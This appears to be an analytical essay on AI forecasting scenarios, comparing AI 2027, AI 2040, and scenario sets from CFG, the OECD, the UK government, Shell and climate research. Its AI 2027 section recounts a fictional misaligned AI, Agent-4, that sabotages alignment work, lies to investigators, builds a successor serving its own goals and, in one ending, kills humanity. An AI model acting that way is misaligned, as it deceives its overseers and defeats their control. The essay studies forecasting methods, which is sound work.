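Those games begin in the story's April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman coder and China has stolen it. The team starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is "anywhere close to a robust prediction". The team expected no major government to intervene before then, but thought governments would consider extreme measures afterwards.

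The story covers 2025 and 2026 a few months at a time and 2027 month by month, so its finest detail is mostly in the part its authors trusted least. The extra detail makes sense because the most happens then, but readers could easily take it as a sign of greater confidence.

Detail makes a story less likely to come true, but Lifland thought specific hypotheses were worth working out because other people can then object to a particular step and propose a different one. The team tried to describe what it thought most likely on the most important questions, such as when AGI arrives, whether it is misaligned and how far the government gets involved, and then had to fill in the remaining details.

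Some of the filled-in details are plainly arbitrary. For example, the US government finances a collaboration with the leading AI company through a specific kind of defence contract. The authors explain in a footnote that they chose this method to be concrete and are not at all confident it is the most likely one. A different arrangement would change almost nothing in the story. China's theft of the leading model matters more, because the later decision about whether to slow down depends on it. If the theft is implausible, much of what follows is implausible too.

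A reader can test any detail in a scenario by asking how the rest of the story would change if that detail were wrong. This separates the claims that the argument needs from those that only make it easier to read. An improbable detail of the second kind is a weak reason to criticize the scenario.

### The case for an early date and the case against

The best reason to set a story early is that people will be least prepared for an early arrival. Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against it by giving short timelines more attention than their probability would justify. He compares them to the mayor of a town beside a volcano that has a 20% chance of erupting next year. The mayor would be irresponsible to plan as if there will be no eruption, even though that is the likelier outcome. The lognormal example gives a similar chance, 19%, that the milestone arrives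 within two years.

An early story is also easier to write well. Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the US president, the leading companies and the main technologies will probably be the same as in early 2026. By 2035, China might have overtaken the United States in chips, unemployment might be in double digits, and an investment bubble might have bankrupted some of today's leading companies. A writer who chooses 2035 has to invent all these details before the AI part of the story can begin, and could get any of them wrong.

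However, an early date will probably pass without the event. In the example, the chance of this is 79% for a story set at the mode. Ord worries that people will then write off the forecasters and the wider community that shares their concerns, and he expects some of this to happen when 2027 comes. Both groups would lose credibility in precisely those futures where they still had time to use it. He thinks people who work on AI risk should be less willing to make claims that would discredit them if AI takes longer.

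The value of an early story also depends on its audience. Ord thinks the professionals who already work on AI risk are hedging strongly towards short timelines and may even be betting on them. Another story set two years ahead would add little for those readers, but could still be useful to a government that has no plan. Lifland said the title of *AI 2027* made people focus on the date more than the team had expected. He still thought many of them had moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could come quickly.

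Gneiting's work offers a way to weigh the harm of setting a story too late against the harm of setting it too early. Suppose each year too late does four times as much harm as each year too early. The best date is then the 20th percentile of the forecast, where the milestone has a 1/(1 + 4) chance of coming earlier. In the lognormal example, that is 2.0 years away, almost the same as the mode, so a writer who uses the mode is in effect treating lateness as almost four times as bad as earliness. If both errors are equally harmful, the best date is the median, at four years.

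But harm to credibility may not build up year by year. If people stop listening as soon as the named date passes, a date one year too early does nearly as much damage as one ten years too early. The harm then depends on the chance that the date passes before the predicted event happens, and moving the story from the mode to the median cuts that chance from 79% to 50%. For a writer who shares Ord's worry, this favours a later date than the four-to-one calculation does. A writer who mainly wants an unprepared government to act has more reason to stay near the mode, provided the odds appear as prominently as the date.

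Some stories avoid the choice. Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, when his median for AGI was around 2029. The story ends in 2026, so it could describe the approach to AGI without dating its arrival. The year in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation. In the story, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040, and without their intervention it would have arrived in 2030. Waiting until 2040 can't prove the recommendation wrong, but if 2030 passes without either superintelligence or an intervention, readers can still count the earlier date as a missed forecast.

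## Why AI 2027 was published with two endings

*AI 2027* tells a single story until October 2027, when it splits in two. In one ending an AI kills almost everyone in 2030, and in the other people stay in control and grow rich. The endings follow from different decisions, and AI advances at almost the same pace in both, so they are not the pessimistic and optimistic ends of a forecast.

### The vote

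By September 2027 in the story, the leading American company, OpenBrain, is running 300,000 copies of an AI named Agent-4. Each copy is better at AI research than any human and thinks roughly 50 times as fast. Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers tried to give it. It plans to design its successor to serve Agent-4's goals instead of OpenBrain's.

Readers learn this directly, but the characters have only circumstantial evidence. An older model, Agent-3, finds that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its work on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been sabotaging them. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity keep detecting thoughts about deception and takeover. Experiments on other models also suggest that the company's methods wouldn't reliably detect scheming in an AI or remove it. Less worried colleagues answer that the probes often raise false alarms,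 and that Agent-4 can't do much harm while Agent-3 monitors it in a secure data centre.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain's safety team wants to shelve Agent-4 and have Agent-3 design a more transparent replacement. A whistleblower leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, and the government sets up a committee of officials and company leaders to oversee OpenBrain. The committee knows that DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is only two months behind. In one ending it votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down.

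### Four months apart

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes some quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve its interests, and Agent-5 wins the trust of the company, the government and the military. On the advice of their AIs, the United States and China build huge robot arsenals, then make peace by handing power to a jointly designed AI. Both countries' AIs were misaligned, so the new one serves neither. In mid-2030 it decides that people are in its way and kills them with biological weapons.

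After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain cuts off the shared memory that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, and brings in dozens of outside alignment researchers. They question isolated copies, catch them telling contradictory lies and shut Agent-4 down. OpenBrain then trains models that reason in readable English, so researchers can see when a model's goals are wrong. The first of these speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president gives it most of its American rivals' computing power. The researchers have an aligned model by January 2028 and a superintelligent one by April. People stay in control, although a small committee holds most of the power.

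The AI Futures Project gives these dates for the main events:

| Event | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | March 2027 | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | August 2027 | August 2027 |
| Committee's vote | October 2027 | October 2027 |
| Superintelligence | December 2027 | April 2028 |
| Deal between the US and China | 2029 | July 2028 |

The decision to slow down delays superintelligence by four months, which is far less than the authors' uncertainty about the technology. In a note, they call the pace of progress during 2027 roughly their median guess, but add that it could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster. At a fifth of the speed, superintelligence would arrive around the end of 2031, four years later than in the race ending. Neither ending shows this possibility, and both have the same date for the superhuman coder, so comparing them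 gives no information about when automation will arrive.

The fast pace also makes the vote difficult. In September, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so giving up its two-month lead would mean losing more than eight years' worth. If research were going at only twice its normal speed, the same two months would mean losing four months' worth, and the committee could more easily choose to wait.

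The endings reflect uncertainty about alignment, but they combine it with the vote on whether to slow down. Racing on could turn out well if the warnings were false alarms, and slowing down could fail if researchers didn't find a solution in time, but the team published neither of those stories. It could have published the same two endings whether it thought slowing down raised the chance of a good outcome from 10% to 20% or from 10% to 90%, so readers can't tell from the endings how much the vote matters.

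### What the second ending was for

The team wrote the race ending first, by repeatedly asking what would happen next without aiming for a particular outcome. For the slowdown ending, it decided in advance that people would remain in control, then looked for the most likely way to get there from the same point in October. Unlike the race ending, the slowdown ending is therefore a forecast that assumes success, and even the most likely route to success may be improbable. The authors preferred the vote to slow down, but they disagreed with many other choices in both endings.

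On AXRP, Daniel Filan asked Eli Lifland why AI 2027 included an ending that the team considered less likely. Lifland, who had to think back to remember the main reasons, said the team wanted to see what success would look like and to show which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them seem more confident of that outcome than they were. Lifland thought two endings would appeal to a wider audience, too.

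The slowdown ending describes well what success would require. Researchers have to catch Agent-4 in its lies, rival companies have to give up their projects without a fight, and China has to refrain from going to war as it falls behind. Readers can judge separately how plausible each of these is. The ending conveys uncertainty less well. It corrects the impression that the authors were sure of extinction, but because both of the opposite endings follow from the same fast progress, a reader could reasonably conclude that the authors were sure progress would be that fast.

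### The good ending that the team could not write

Lifland and his colleagues spent a while trying to write a good ending that would still work if researchers couldn't solve alignment in two or three months, but every version seemed unrealistic. A longer pause would require some way to stop China from taking the lead. In October 2027 of the story, the options are to sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or to negotiate a treaty at the last minute. In the published slowdown ending, diplomats consider a treaty that December. China wants a mutual slowdown, and both countries have been working on ways to verify one, but neither trusts the other to comply, so they do nothing.

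Lifland thought the failed attempt was valuable because it showed the team how hard it was to find plausible geopolitical conditions that would give alignment researchers much more time. He thought all the authors would agree that the people in the published ending couldn't be very confident of success and didn't have enough leeway. *AI 202X*, a later post that builds on the scenario, quotes the authors as saying that the ending makes optimistic assumptions about technical alignment.

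In an interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), Kokotajlo has since explained why he expects alignment to take more than a year rather than a few months. A misaligned AI that understands its situation may hide its goals until it no longer needs to, so researchers can't simply test a model, fix what they find and repeat. Developers may also change their methods several times on the way to superintelligence, and may have to stop and start again each time. Some safety measures could make training itself take longer. If he is right, a committee that voted to slow down for a few months might well lose control anyway.

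The team's failure is better evidence about the situation in its story in October 2027 than about slowdowns in general. By then the lead is two months, China has already stolen one model, and a misaligned AI runs much of the company's research. An earlier slowdown would leave more options.

### Two buttons

The authors wrote in the text that they thought the race ending was more likely. But on the scenario's website, readers choose between two buttons, one for each ending, and neither shows a probability. The page therefore doesn't show whether the authors thought the race ending was slightly more likely or twenty times as likely. A 6–4 vote in each direction adds to the impression of even odds. Lifland said that the authors disagreed about the exact chance of the slowdown going well, but they could have printed a range of their estimates beside each button.

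Some commentators ignored the second ending. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, describes AI 2027 as a story in which AGI arrives in 2027 and soon kills everyone. Semafor summarizes it as a prediction that humanity won't survive if AI progress continues unchecked. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* more carefully calls extinction "one possible ending". Three articles are too few to establish what most readers believed, but they show that publishing a second ending didn't reliably make the authors seem less certain of the first.

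### The slow takeoff that nobody wrote

Lifland considers slower takeoffs plausible, but harder to analyse and less pressing. The story takes nine months to get from a superhuman coder to superintelligence. His takeoff forecast from early 2026 had a median of two years and about a one-in-five chance of more than ten. A lognormal curve through those two points puts about 70% of the probability on takeoffs slower than the story's, and about 37% on takeoffs more than five times as long.

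The comparison exaggerates the gap a little, because Lifland's forecast starts from an automated coder, which would probably arrive slightly earlier than a superhuman coder. His views may also have changed since the team published the story. But even a story at the authors' median pace leaves out the slower takeoffs, to which they give half their probability.

It is reasonable to consider slow takeoffs less pressing, because a government that notices a ten-year takeoff in its second year still has time to respond, while one that notices a nine-month takeoff in its second month may not. If a fast takeoff has a 30% chance and a slow one 70%, a story about a fast takeoff is the better choice if preparing for a fast one does more than 2.3 times as much good as preparing for a slow one. That is easy to believe for the first story but harder for the next one, because readers already have a detailed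 account of a fast takeoff.

Slow takeoffs, like late dates, are also harder to analyse because the writer has to invent more of the world in between, and they raise different problems. In *AI 2027*, AI does a quarter of the remote-work jobs that existed in 2024, but American unemployment has risen by only about one percentage point in the year before the vote. If the same progress took ten years, mass unemployment could be the main political issue long before anyone had to decide whether to trust a superhuman AI researcher.

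The team considered many other branches while writing and offered thousands of dollars in prizes for readers' own scenarios. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), a later branch, gives OpenBrain two American rivals that are only a month behind and changes what happens with Agent-4. This fills a gap, because Lifland thought close competition could greatly change the range of outcomes. For example, it would probably shorten the delay between a company building a model and the public seeing what it can do. But this branch also takes place in 2027, so it doesn't cover a later start. Covering different speeds takes a set of scenarios designed for that purpose.

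### A late date that is not a slow forecast

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which superintelligence arrives about twelve years later than in *AI 2027*. The group presents it as a recommendation rather than a forecast of slow technical progress. Without government action, superintelligence in the scenario would have arrived in 2030, so the technology is only two or three years slower than in *AI 2027*, and policy accounts for the other ten years. Thomas Larsen, who worked on both scenarios, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that he expects the present course to compress the development into a single year, while the plan would spread it over perhaps a decade.

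Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the late 2020s, the American president offers China a joint system for regulating AI. Each country discloses where its AI chips are and moves them to data centres that the other can inspect. The two governments also control the supply of new chips. They then raise a shared limit on AI capability, pausing in the mid-2030s when AI reaches roughly the level of top human geniuses. These AIs work on alignment under heavy guard until people trust them enough to go further.

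The length of the delay depends mainly on how long such a deal could last. Alexander notes that the START treaties on nuclear weapons held for decades, while the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. The team expects inspectors to find about 98.5% of existing chips, and calculates that a country that hid the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to build a dangerous AI with them. Better chips and algorithms would eventually let people build one on computers too small to monitor. These limits favour finishing within a decade or two, but they don't measure how hard superintelligence is to build. Alexander writes that the story reaches superintelligence so soon after its alignment work only for "narrative flow", and that waiting until 2100 would be fine if the AIs needed the time.

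Even with the delay, *AI 2040* moves much faster than most forecasts. Its economy grows by about 85% a year by 2032–33, and only 8% of Americans have jobs by 2036–37, according to Rodriguez and Cox. Neither *AI 2040* nor *AI 2027* represents the Forecasting Research Institute panel's conditional median of 2050 for AGI.

The new scenario resembles the good ending that the team had failed to write. It gives alignment researchers about a decade instead of a few months, and negotiations begin before the crisis. To make this possible, the team gave up some realism about the United States, which makes only good decisions in the story, while every other country still acts in its own interest. The team thinks China would plausibly agree to an enforced tie, because it shares many of the same fears and is losing the race.

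The authors give Plan A, or something like it, a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it happens. This implies a 4–17% chance that the world follows such a plan and avoids catastrophe.

### Objections to Plan A

Semafor compares Plan A to a fairy tale in which world leaders suddenly put aside politics and greed. The authors already concede much of this objection by giving the plan a low probability. A commenter on their announcement objected more specifically that a government frightened of superintelligence might take over the AI companies. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* includes a mild form of this, but the commenter found no such takeover in Plan A. Semafor also asked Kokotajlo whether a more optimistic message about AI and prosperity might be a better sales pitch. He replied that the goal was careful analysis rather than persuasion,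 and that he hoped more savvy people would turn it into a compelling plan.

In *Superintelligence soon*, a post in his pro-growth newsletter, Pethokoukis (2026) says he thinks the economic argument is weak even for readers who accept the technical one, which makes him doubt the policy recommendations that rest on it. He suggests that readers can dismiss a whole scenario if one of its key premises is plainly absurd, just as jurors may disregard all of a witness's testimony if they catch the witness lying about one important fact.

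The authors argue that growth would be this rapid because AIs would do experts' work more cheaply and quickly than people, and the number of AIs would double once or twice a year. The supply of workers would then no longer limit growth. In the story, growth is so fast that governments limit it to one doubling a year. Alexander, writing before Pethokoukis and speaking only for himself, had argued that this abundance makes a slowdown acceptable, since people who want double-digit growth in the 2030s would get triple-digit growth instead.

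Pethokoukis's rule is too strict, because some parts of the plan depend on growth much more than others. Inspectors could check data centres just as well in an economy growing at 3% a year. But the plan's payments to citizens start at $25,000 per person in 2033 and reach $1.6 million in 2035, which would be impossible without explosive growth. If Pethokoukis is right about the economics, the plan could still reduce the danger from AI, but Alexander could no longer promise that it would make nearly everyone richer.

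Alexander concedes that if AI is on course to produce only a few impressive innovations in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything, and he thinks Plan A would then hardly matter. A reader on Astral Codex Ten questioned this, because people who expect AI to be a normal technology recommend very different preparations. The reader asked what the downsides of Plan A would be if progress turned out to be slow, and guessed its defenders would answer that mishandling a slow transition does less harm than mishandling a fast one.

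Kokotajlo's team estimates that the monitoring equipment would add only 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre. A limit on AI capability would also do little harm until companies could reach it. Joint control of nearly all the world's AI chips could do more harm, for instance by delaying useful products or protecting established companies from competition. How much harm it might do depends on how a slow takeoff would unfold, which neither of the group's scenarios describes.

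## How sets of fast and slow scenarios are built

A team that wants to cover both fast and slow progress usually plans several scenarios together. It lists the forces that could shape the future and keeps those that are both important and uncertain. Each becomes an axis with two ends, such as fast and slow progress. The team lists every combination of ends, discards those that make no sense, and writes stories for a few that would call for different decisions.

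The oil company Shell made scenario planning famous in the 1970s, and one of the people who ran its scenario work came to think that crossing axes was only a first step in building scenarios.

### What Shell learned from its first grid

In *Scenarios*, Pierre Wack (1985) describes an early trial at Shell's French subsidiary. The planners built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: how much natural gas would be available, and whether France would relax rules that favoured its national oil companies. The scenarios were little help because they led only to obvious strategies that conflicted with one another.

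By studying the uncertainties, Shell's planners learned that part of the future was already settled. Wack compares this to heavy rain on the upper Ganges, after which people in Benares can expect high water about a week later. The settled part was the end of plentiful oil. No exporting country had both large reserves and a use for much more income, so none had a reason to pump as much as consumers would want. The planners still didn't know when the shortage would come or how governments would react.

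Shell's 1972 set contained six scenarios. In three of them, oil ran short in 1975, and they differed in how the world responded. The other three assumed that energy would somehow remain sufficient, and the planners included them mainly to show managers how much would have to go right. One of these, the "three miracles" scenario, required large discoveries in every oil region. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of one at about 30% per region. If there were four regions with independent odds, the chance of large discoveries in all four would be under 1%.

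The shortage came in the autumn of 1973, earlier than in the scenarios. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), Shell's scenarios were never really about prediction. Wack judged them by whether managers changed their plans. The 1972 set did poorly by that standard, since at most a third of Shell's main decision-making centres were acting on it. Wack also concluded that six scenarios were far too many.

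The 1973 set added two "phantom" scenarios, in which the same disruption arrived 5 or 15 years late. Shell used them to estimate how much it would regret preparing too early. A similar pair for AI would describe the same takeoff starting at two later dates. A government could use the pair to estimate what its preparations would cost if timelines turned out to be long.

### From 512 combinations to five stories

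The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, published *Advanced AI: Possible Futures* in July 2025. CFG's web page *The future of AI* introduces the scenarios with two axes. Progress is either fast, because automated research leads to fully autonomous general-purpose agents, or gradual. Development is either centralised under one dominant actor or spread across several competitors.

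Two axes with two ends each give only four combinations, so they can't have produced the project's five scenarios. CFG built the scenarios from more factors, and the axes help readers navigate them.

CFG began with 25 factors that could change major decisions about AI. It then set aside those that were mainly causes or effects of other factors, such as a recession or job losses, and kept nine. Each became a yes-or-no question with a threshold. For example, automated AI research counts as achieved if AI speeds up the whole research process at least threefold. The other questions ask about:

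- AI agents that can do routine office work
- safeguards against misuse
- a reliable way to align very capable AI
- an American lead over China of less than a year
- a single developer at least a year ahead of all others
- powerful open-weight models, which anyone can download
- a state-backed race between the US and China
- a binding international agreement on AI safety.

Nine yes-or-no questions have 2^9, or 512, combinations of answers. CFG describes four rules for discarding some of them. It dropped arms races without automated research as unrealistic. It dropped combinations with neither automated research nor reliable alignment, because misalignment matters less when AI is less capable. It considered a clear front-runner incompatible with a narrow American lead over China unless there was an international agreement. It kept powerful open-weight models only where somebody misuses them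 on a large scale, because it considered misuse more relevant to policy, not because it thought harmless open models were unlikely.

These four rules leave 210 combinations if nothing else is discarded. CFG then grouped them into ten stories by judging which differences mattered to policymakers, and revised the stories after expert feedback. Most of the narrowing therefore came from judgement rather than logic, and another team could have written ten quite different stories from the same 210 combinations.

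Even the logical rules can remove more scenarios than a team intends. CFG defines a narrow American lead as less than a year. Taken literally, that includes cases where America is behind, so CFG's rule about front-runners excludes any future in which a Chinese company leads everyone else by a year and there is no international agreement.

The final set has five scenarios with two endings each:

| Scenario | Pace | Initial yearly growth of the largest training run | Endings |
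|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Gradual | 2.5-fold | A Bright Winter; Decentralised Mayhem |
| Big AI | Gradual | 3-fold | The Agent Economy; Silicon Blackmail |
| Diplomacy | Fast | 3.25-fold | Licensed Utopia; Unstable Pause |
| Arms Race | Fast | 3.25-fold | Hot War; Multipolar World |
| Take-off | Fast | 3.5-fold | The Cognitive Revolution; Loss of Control |

Take-off and Arms Race each have two endings. In Take-off, AI automates research to the same degree in both endings, but people keep control in only one. Arms Race ends in either war or a long standoff. CFG added the standoff after reviewers argued that rivalry need not lead to fighting.

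In Plateau, however, the endings depend on how well the technology works. The leading company trains a model with five times as much computing power as any earlier public model. In A Bright Winter, the model disappoints, investors lose interest, and society has time to adapt. In Decentralised Mayhem, the model works. A rival then releases an open-weight model that is nearly as good, somebody strips out its safeguards, and a wave of cyberattacks follows.

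Both endings include open-weight models, which do little harm in the good ending because they are weaker. The pair is therefore not a clear argument against open-weight models. To isolate the effect of open release, CFG would have needed a third ending in which the new model works and nobody publishes a comparable one.

### Varying only the speed

A simpler kind of set follows one variable. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, a paper for the OECD by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes four paths for AI capabilities. To make the paths concrete, it estimates AI's 50% time horizon on software tasks in mid-2030 and compares each path to the history of another technology.

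| Path | Assumption about task length | Software tasks in mid-2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Doubles once more and stops | 4 hours | Speed of passenger aircraft |
| Progress slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer than the last | 2 days | Discovery of antibiotics |
| Progress continues | Every doubling takes the same time | 24 days | Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | Over a month | Cost of DNA sequencing |

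The last three paths differ only in the growth parameter, which also has the largest effect on the AI Futures Project's dates. The table's "days" seem to be 24 hours of work each. A two-hour horizon in late 2025 that doubled every seven months would reach roughly 500 to 600 hours by mid-2030, which is 24 of these days or about 70 ordinary working days.

The stall figure was soon out of date. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025 and published in February 2026. By then, METR's estimate for the best model was already about 12 hours, three times the level at which the OECD's path stops. Progress could still stall, but only at a higher level.

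Each path can also have several causes. Progress might stall because larger models are no longer better, because investors pull out, or because governments deliberately stop development. Grouping these causes into one path suits a ministry that only wants to know what AI will be able to do. It is less useful to a ministry deciding whether to slow AI down, because the stall path combines cases where a slowdown was unnecessary with cases where it worked.

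The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, gives much the same range. According to the report, progress by 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI speeds up AI research. The two documents are not independent, because Hobbs and colleagues interviewed Bengio and drew on discussions with his report's writing team.

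A range from no further progress to superintelligence is unlikely to be wrong, but it does little to help a government with a limited budget set priorities. The experts the OECD consulted expected performance in 2030 that matched the slowing and continuing paths, though they all thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible.

### Holding the speed fixed

The British government's set comes closer to separating the pace of technology from other factors. For the original 2023 version, the government crossed five uncertainties to get 32 combinations and removed the incoherent ones to reach a shortlist of 13, from which experts voted for the final five. The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) updates the set with six uncertainties: capability, access to models, security, adoption, the effect on jobs and international cooperation.

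The five new scenarios cover three speeds of AI progress. In two of them, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, AI progresses equally slowly. In Slow Burn, security measures contain most of the harm and few people lose their jobs. In Open Frontier, openly available models nearly match the best closed ones, criminals use them widely, and many more jobs disappear. Comparing the two shows how much outcomes could differ at the same rate of progress. A second pair allows the same comparison for continued progress.

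Only one scenario, Take-Off, covers the fastest speed of AI progress. In it, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive work by 2029 and has hidden goals, while the US and China race each other and neglect safety. Without a second scenario at the same speed, readers can't tell which dangers come from the speed and which from the race.

The low end of the range has risen since the OECD's paper. Even the lowest capability score in the British set describes AI substantially better than the systems of mid-2026, so none of its scenarios has progress stalling at that level. The set also leaves out any action by the British government, so that officials can test their own policies against each scenario. The scenarios are therefore conditional forecasts, but the set doesn't give their probabilities.

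appliedAI Institute's *AI Scenarios for Europe* goes further in simplifying. It offers three projections of capability at different speeds over 36 months and makes clear that they are not full scenarios. That avoids mixing speed with politics, but readers have to work out the consequences themselves.

### The dispute over probabilities

The CFG, OECD and British sets don't include probabilities. CFG considered adding them but wanted policymakers to take each future seriously instead of focusing on the most likely one. Hobbs and colleagues thought the evidence was too uncertain to assign them. The Government Office for Science left likelihoods out of its scope, and argues that calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty.

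Assigning probabilities to scenarios is also technically difficult, because probabilities add up to 100% only if the outcomes cover every possibility and don't overlap. The OECD's paths don't cover every possibility, and the British scenarios can overlap, since the world might move from one to another. The probability of any one detailed story is also close to zero, so a useful probability has to apply to the broader class of futures that the story represents.

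Readers who are given no probabilities may assume that every scenario is equally likely. Three of CFG's five scenarios have fast progress, which would imply a 60% chance of it. One of the five British scenarios is a take-off, which would imply a 20% chance. The definitions differ, but both percentages come from decisions about how many scenarios to write for each speed, not from anyone's forecast.

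Counting combinations would be even more misleading. Of the 210 that survive CFG's four rules, 168 (80%) include automated AI research. The rules discard many more combinations without it, because CFG saw fewer differences worth exploring in those futures. Part of the range can therefore make up most of a set because it is interesting to explore, even if it is unlikely.

Shell's planners always made some use of likelihood. They told managers that the scenarios with an oil shortage were the most likely, and used the 30% estimates to discredit one of the alternatives. Wack wrote that people who make decisions under uncertainty have a right to know how great the uncertainty is.

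### What happened with climate scenarios

Climate researchers argued about how to build sets of scenarios two decades before the AI sets appeared. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions. It grouped them into four families by whether societies put economic growth or the environment first and whether the world became more global or more regional. The panel assumed no new climate policies, called all the scenarios equally sound and gave no probabilities.

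The climate scientist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that the experts who had built the scenarios should estimate how likely dangerous warming was. He said governments needed this estimate to decide how much to spend on avoiding such warming, and that if the experts didn't provide it, people who knew less would.

He also warned that equally likely scenarios don't make every amount of warming equally likely. Warming depends both on emissions and on how strongly the climate responds to them. If each worked like a fair die and warming depended on the total, the highest total would have a 1-in-36 chance and the middle total a 1-in-6 chance. A reader who sees only the lowest and highest figures could easily give the extremes too much weight.

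Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, refused to assign probabilities in a reply later that year. They argued that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated measurements. Future emissions depend on social and political choices, and nobody can rerun history to see how often people choose differently. They feared that experts' guesses would give a false impression of precision and hide the uncertainty.

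Their argument is strongest where an outcome depends on the reader's own decision. It would be odd to tell the American president that a treaty with China has a 10% chance when the president is deciding whether to propose one. The argument is weaker for questions such as how quickly AI would improve without government intervention. Forecasters can't rerun that history either, but the answer doesn't depend on what the reader chooses. A set of scenarios could therefore give probabilities for the speed of progress under stated policies and leave the policies as choices.

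Readers still picked a default scenario when researchers declined to assign probabilities. A later set of climate pathways included one called RCP8.5, with emissions near the top of the published range. In a 2020 *Nature* comment, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that scientists, policymakers and journalists had widely treated it as "business as usual". RCP8.5 implied about 5°C of warming by the end of the century, while existing policies pointed to about 3°C, and it required coal use to grow fivefold. Hausfather and Peters wanted researchers to label it an unlikely worst case and to use more plausible pathways alongside it.

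Christopher Schwalm and colleagues replied in a journal article the same year that RCP8.5 had matched total carbon dioxide emissions since 2005 to within 1% and was still useful for studying risks up to mid-century. Both sides could be right, because pathways that are close together for the first 15 years can be far apart by 2100. Likewise, an AI scenario could match events for a year or two, but that would be little evidence that its later, more dramatic part is likely.

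The comparison also has limits. Researchers feed emissions pathways into climate models, so a mistaken default could spread through thousands of studies, while AI scenarios mostly influence the people who read them. But the fastest scenario in an AI set is as easy to misread as RCP8.5 was, because it often shows what would happen if governments took no new action.

### Asking experts which future is closest

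In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel short descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. This let it get numbers for scenarios that would otherwise be too detailed or overlapping. In the slow scenario, AI is a useful assistant but does not transform society. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and does years of research in days or weeks.

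The institute then asked experts to forecast what share of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each description as the closest match to reality. The average expert forecast 28% for slow progress and 23% for rapid progress, leaving 49% for moderate progress.

Asking for the closest match solves the technical problem, because each panelist will have to pick one of the three scenarios whatever happens, and none has to come true in every detail. But the answers are forecasts of the panel's vote, not quite probabilities of an outcome. A forecaster who expected a unanimous panel and gave rapid progress a 23% chance would answer 23%, and so would one who was certain that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress.

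If we treat the figures as rough probabilities anyway, a precaution that helps only if progress is rapid is worth taking when its benefit in that case is more than about 4.3 times its cost. Without probabilities, a government can use scenarios to find policies that work well in all of them, but it can't tell whether to pay for a policy that helps in only a few.

The descriptions also combine several abilities. By 2030, AI might do research as in the rapid future while robots remain as limited as in the slow one, and panelists would have to decide which mattered more. Hobbs and colleagues allow for uneven progress with eight variations on their four paths, including one in which AI becomes very capable at digital work but remains poor at physical tasks. Adding such variations to the panel's question would describe the future better but split the forecast into more categories, each harder to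 judge.

### A slow future by other authors

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who disagreed with *AI 2027*, wrote its best-known slow counterpart, the essay *AI as Normal Technology*. Both were published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and they reject the idea that it will soon become an agent beyond human control.

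They separate inventing AI methods from building useful products with them and from getting people and organisations to adopt those products. Each stage has its own speed limit. A hospital, for example, needs evidence that a tool is safe, and it may need new rules and ways of working before the tool saves any time. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because their owners first had to redesign the buildings and the work around the motors.

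Slow adoption alone doesn't rule out the events of *AI 2027*, most of which happen inside one company that is eager to use its own AI. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore also argue that research will be slow, because much useful knowledge comes only from trying things in the real world. This is close to Tom Reed's argument that data would delay a takeoff. If automated researchers could learn enough from experiments on their own chips, *AI as Normal Technology* could be wrong about the pace of research at the leading AI company even if it is right that hospitals will adopt AI slowly.

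The two works are also hard to compare because they take different forms. *AI 2027* is a story with dates, characters and a crisis. *AI as Normal Technology* is an argument without a month-by-month story, so it makes fewer specific claims that could turn out wrong, but it gives readers less idea of what 2032 would be like if it is right.

In November 2025, Narayanan, Kapoor and several of the *AI 2027* authors published a joint statement in the magazine *Asterisk*. They agreed that AI would behave as a normal technology until somebody built what they called strong AGI, and that strong AGI would not be normal if it were built in the near future. Much of their disagreement is therefore about timelines, although the two sides had seemed to be describing different kinds of technology.

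They also agreed that AI would probably soon reach top scores on most existing benchmarks but might still fail at mundane tasks, and that strong AGI might not arrive this decade. They accepted that alignment was unsolved, that AI should not control critical systems, and that governments should require more transparency and learn to track the industry themselves. Both sides thought a secret intelligence explosion would be bad and that governments should watch for one.

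Scenario planners look for policies that make sense in very different futures, and this statement contains several. These policies are more convincing than a similar list from one team because people who believe in each future have endorsed them. But agreement on transparency doesn't settle harder questions, such as whether to limit the spread of powerful models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer making society more resilient, partly because such limits could concentrate power in a few companies. A government would still have to decide how much weight to give each view.

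### One team or rival teams

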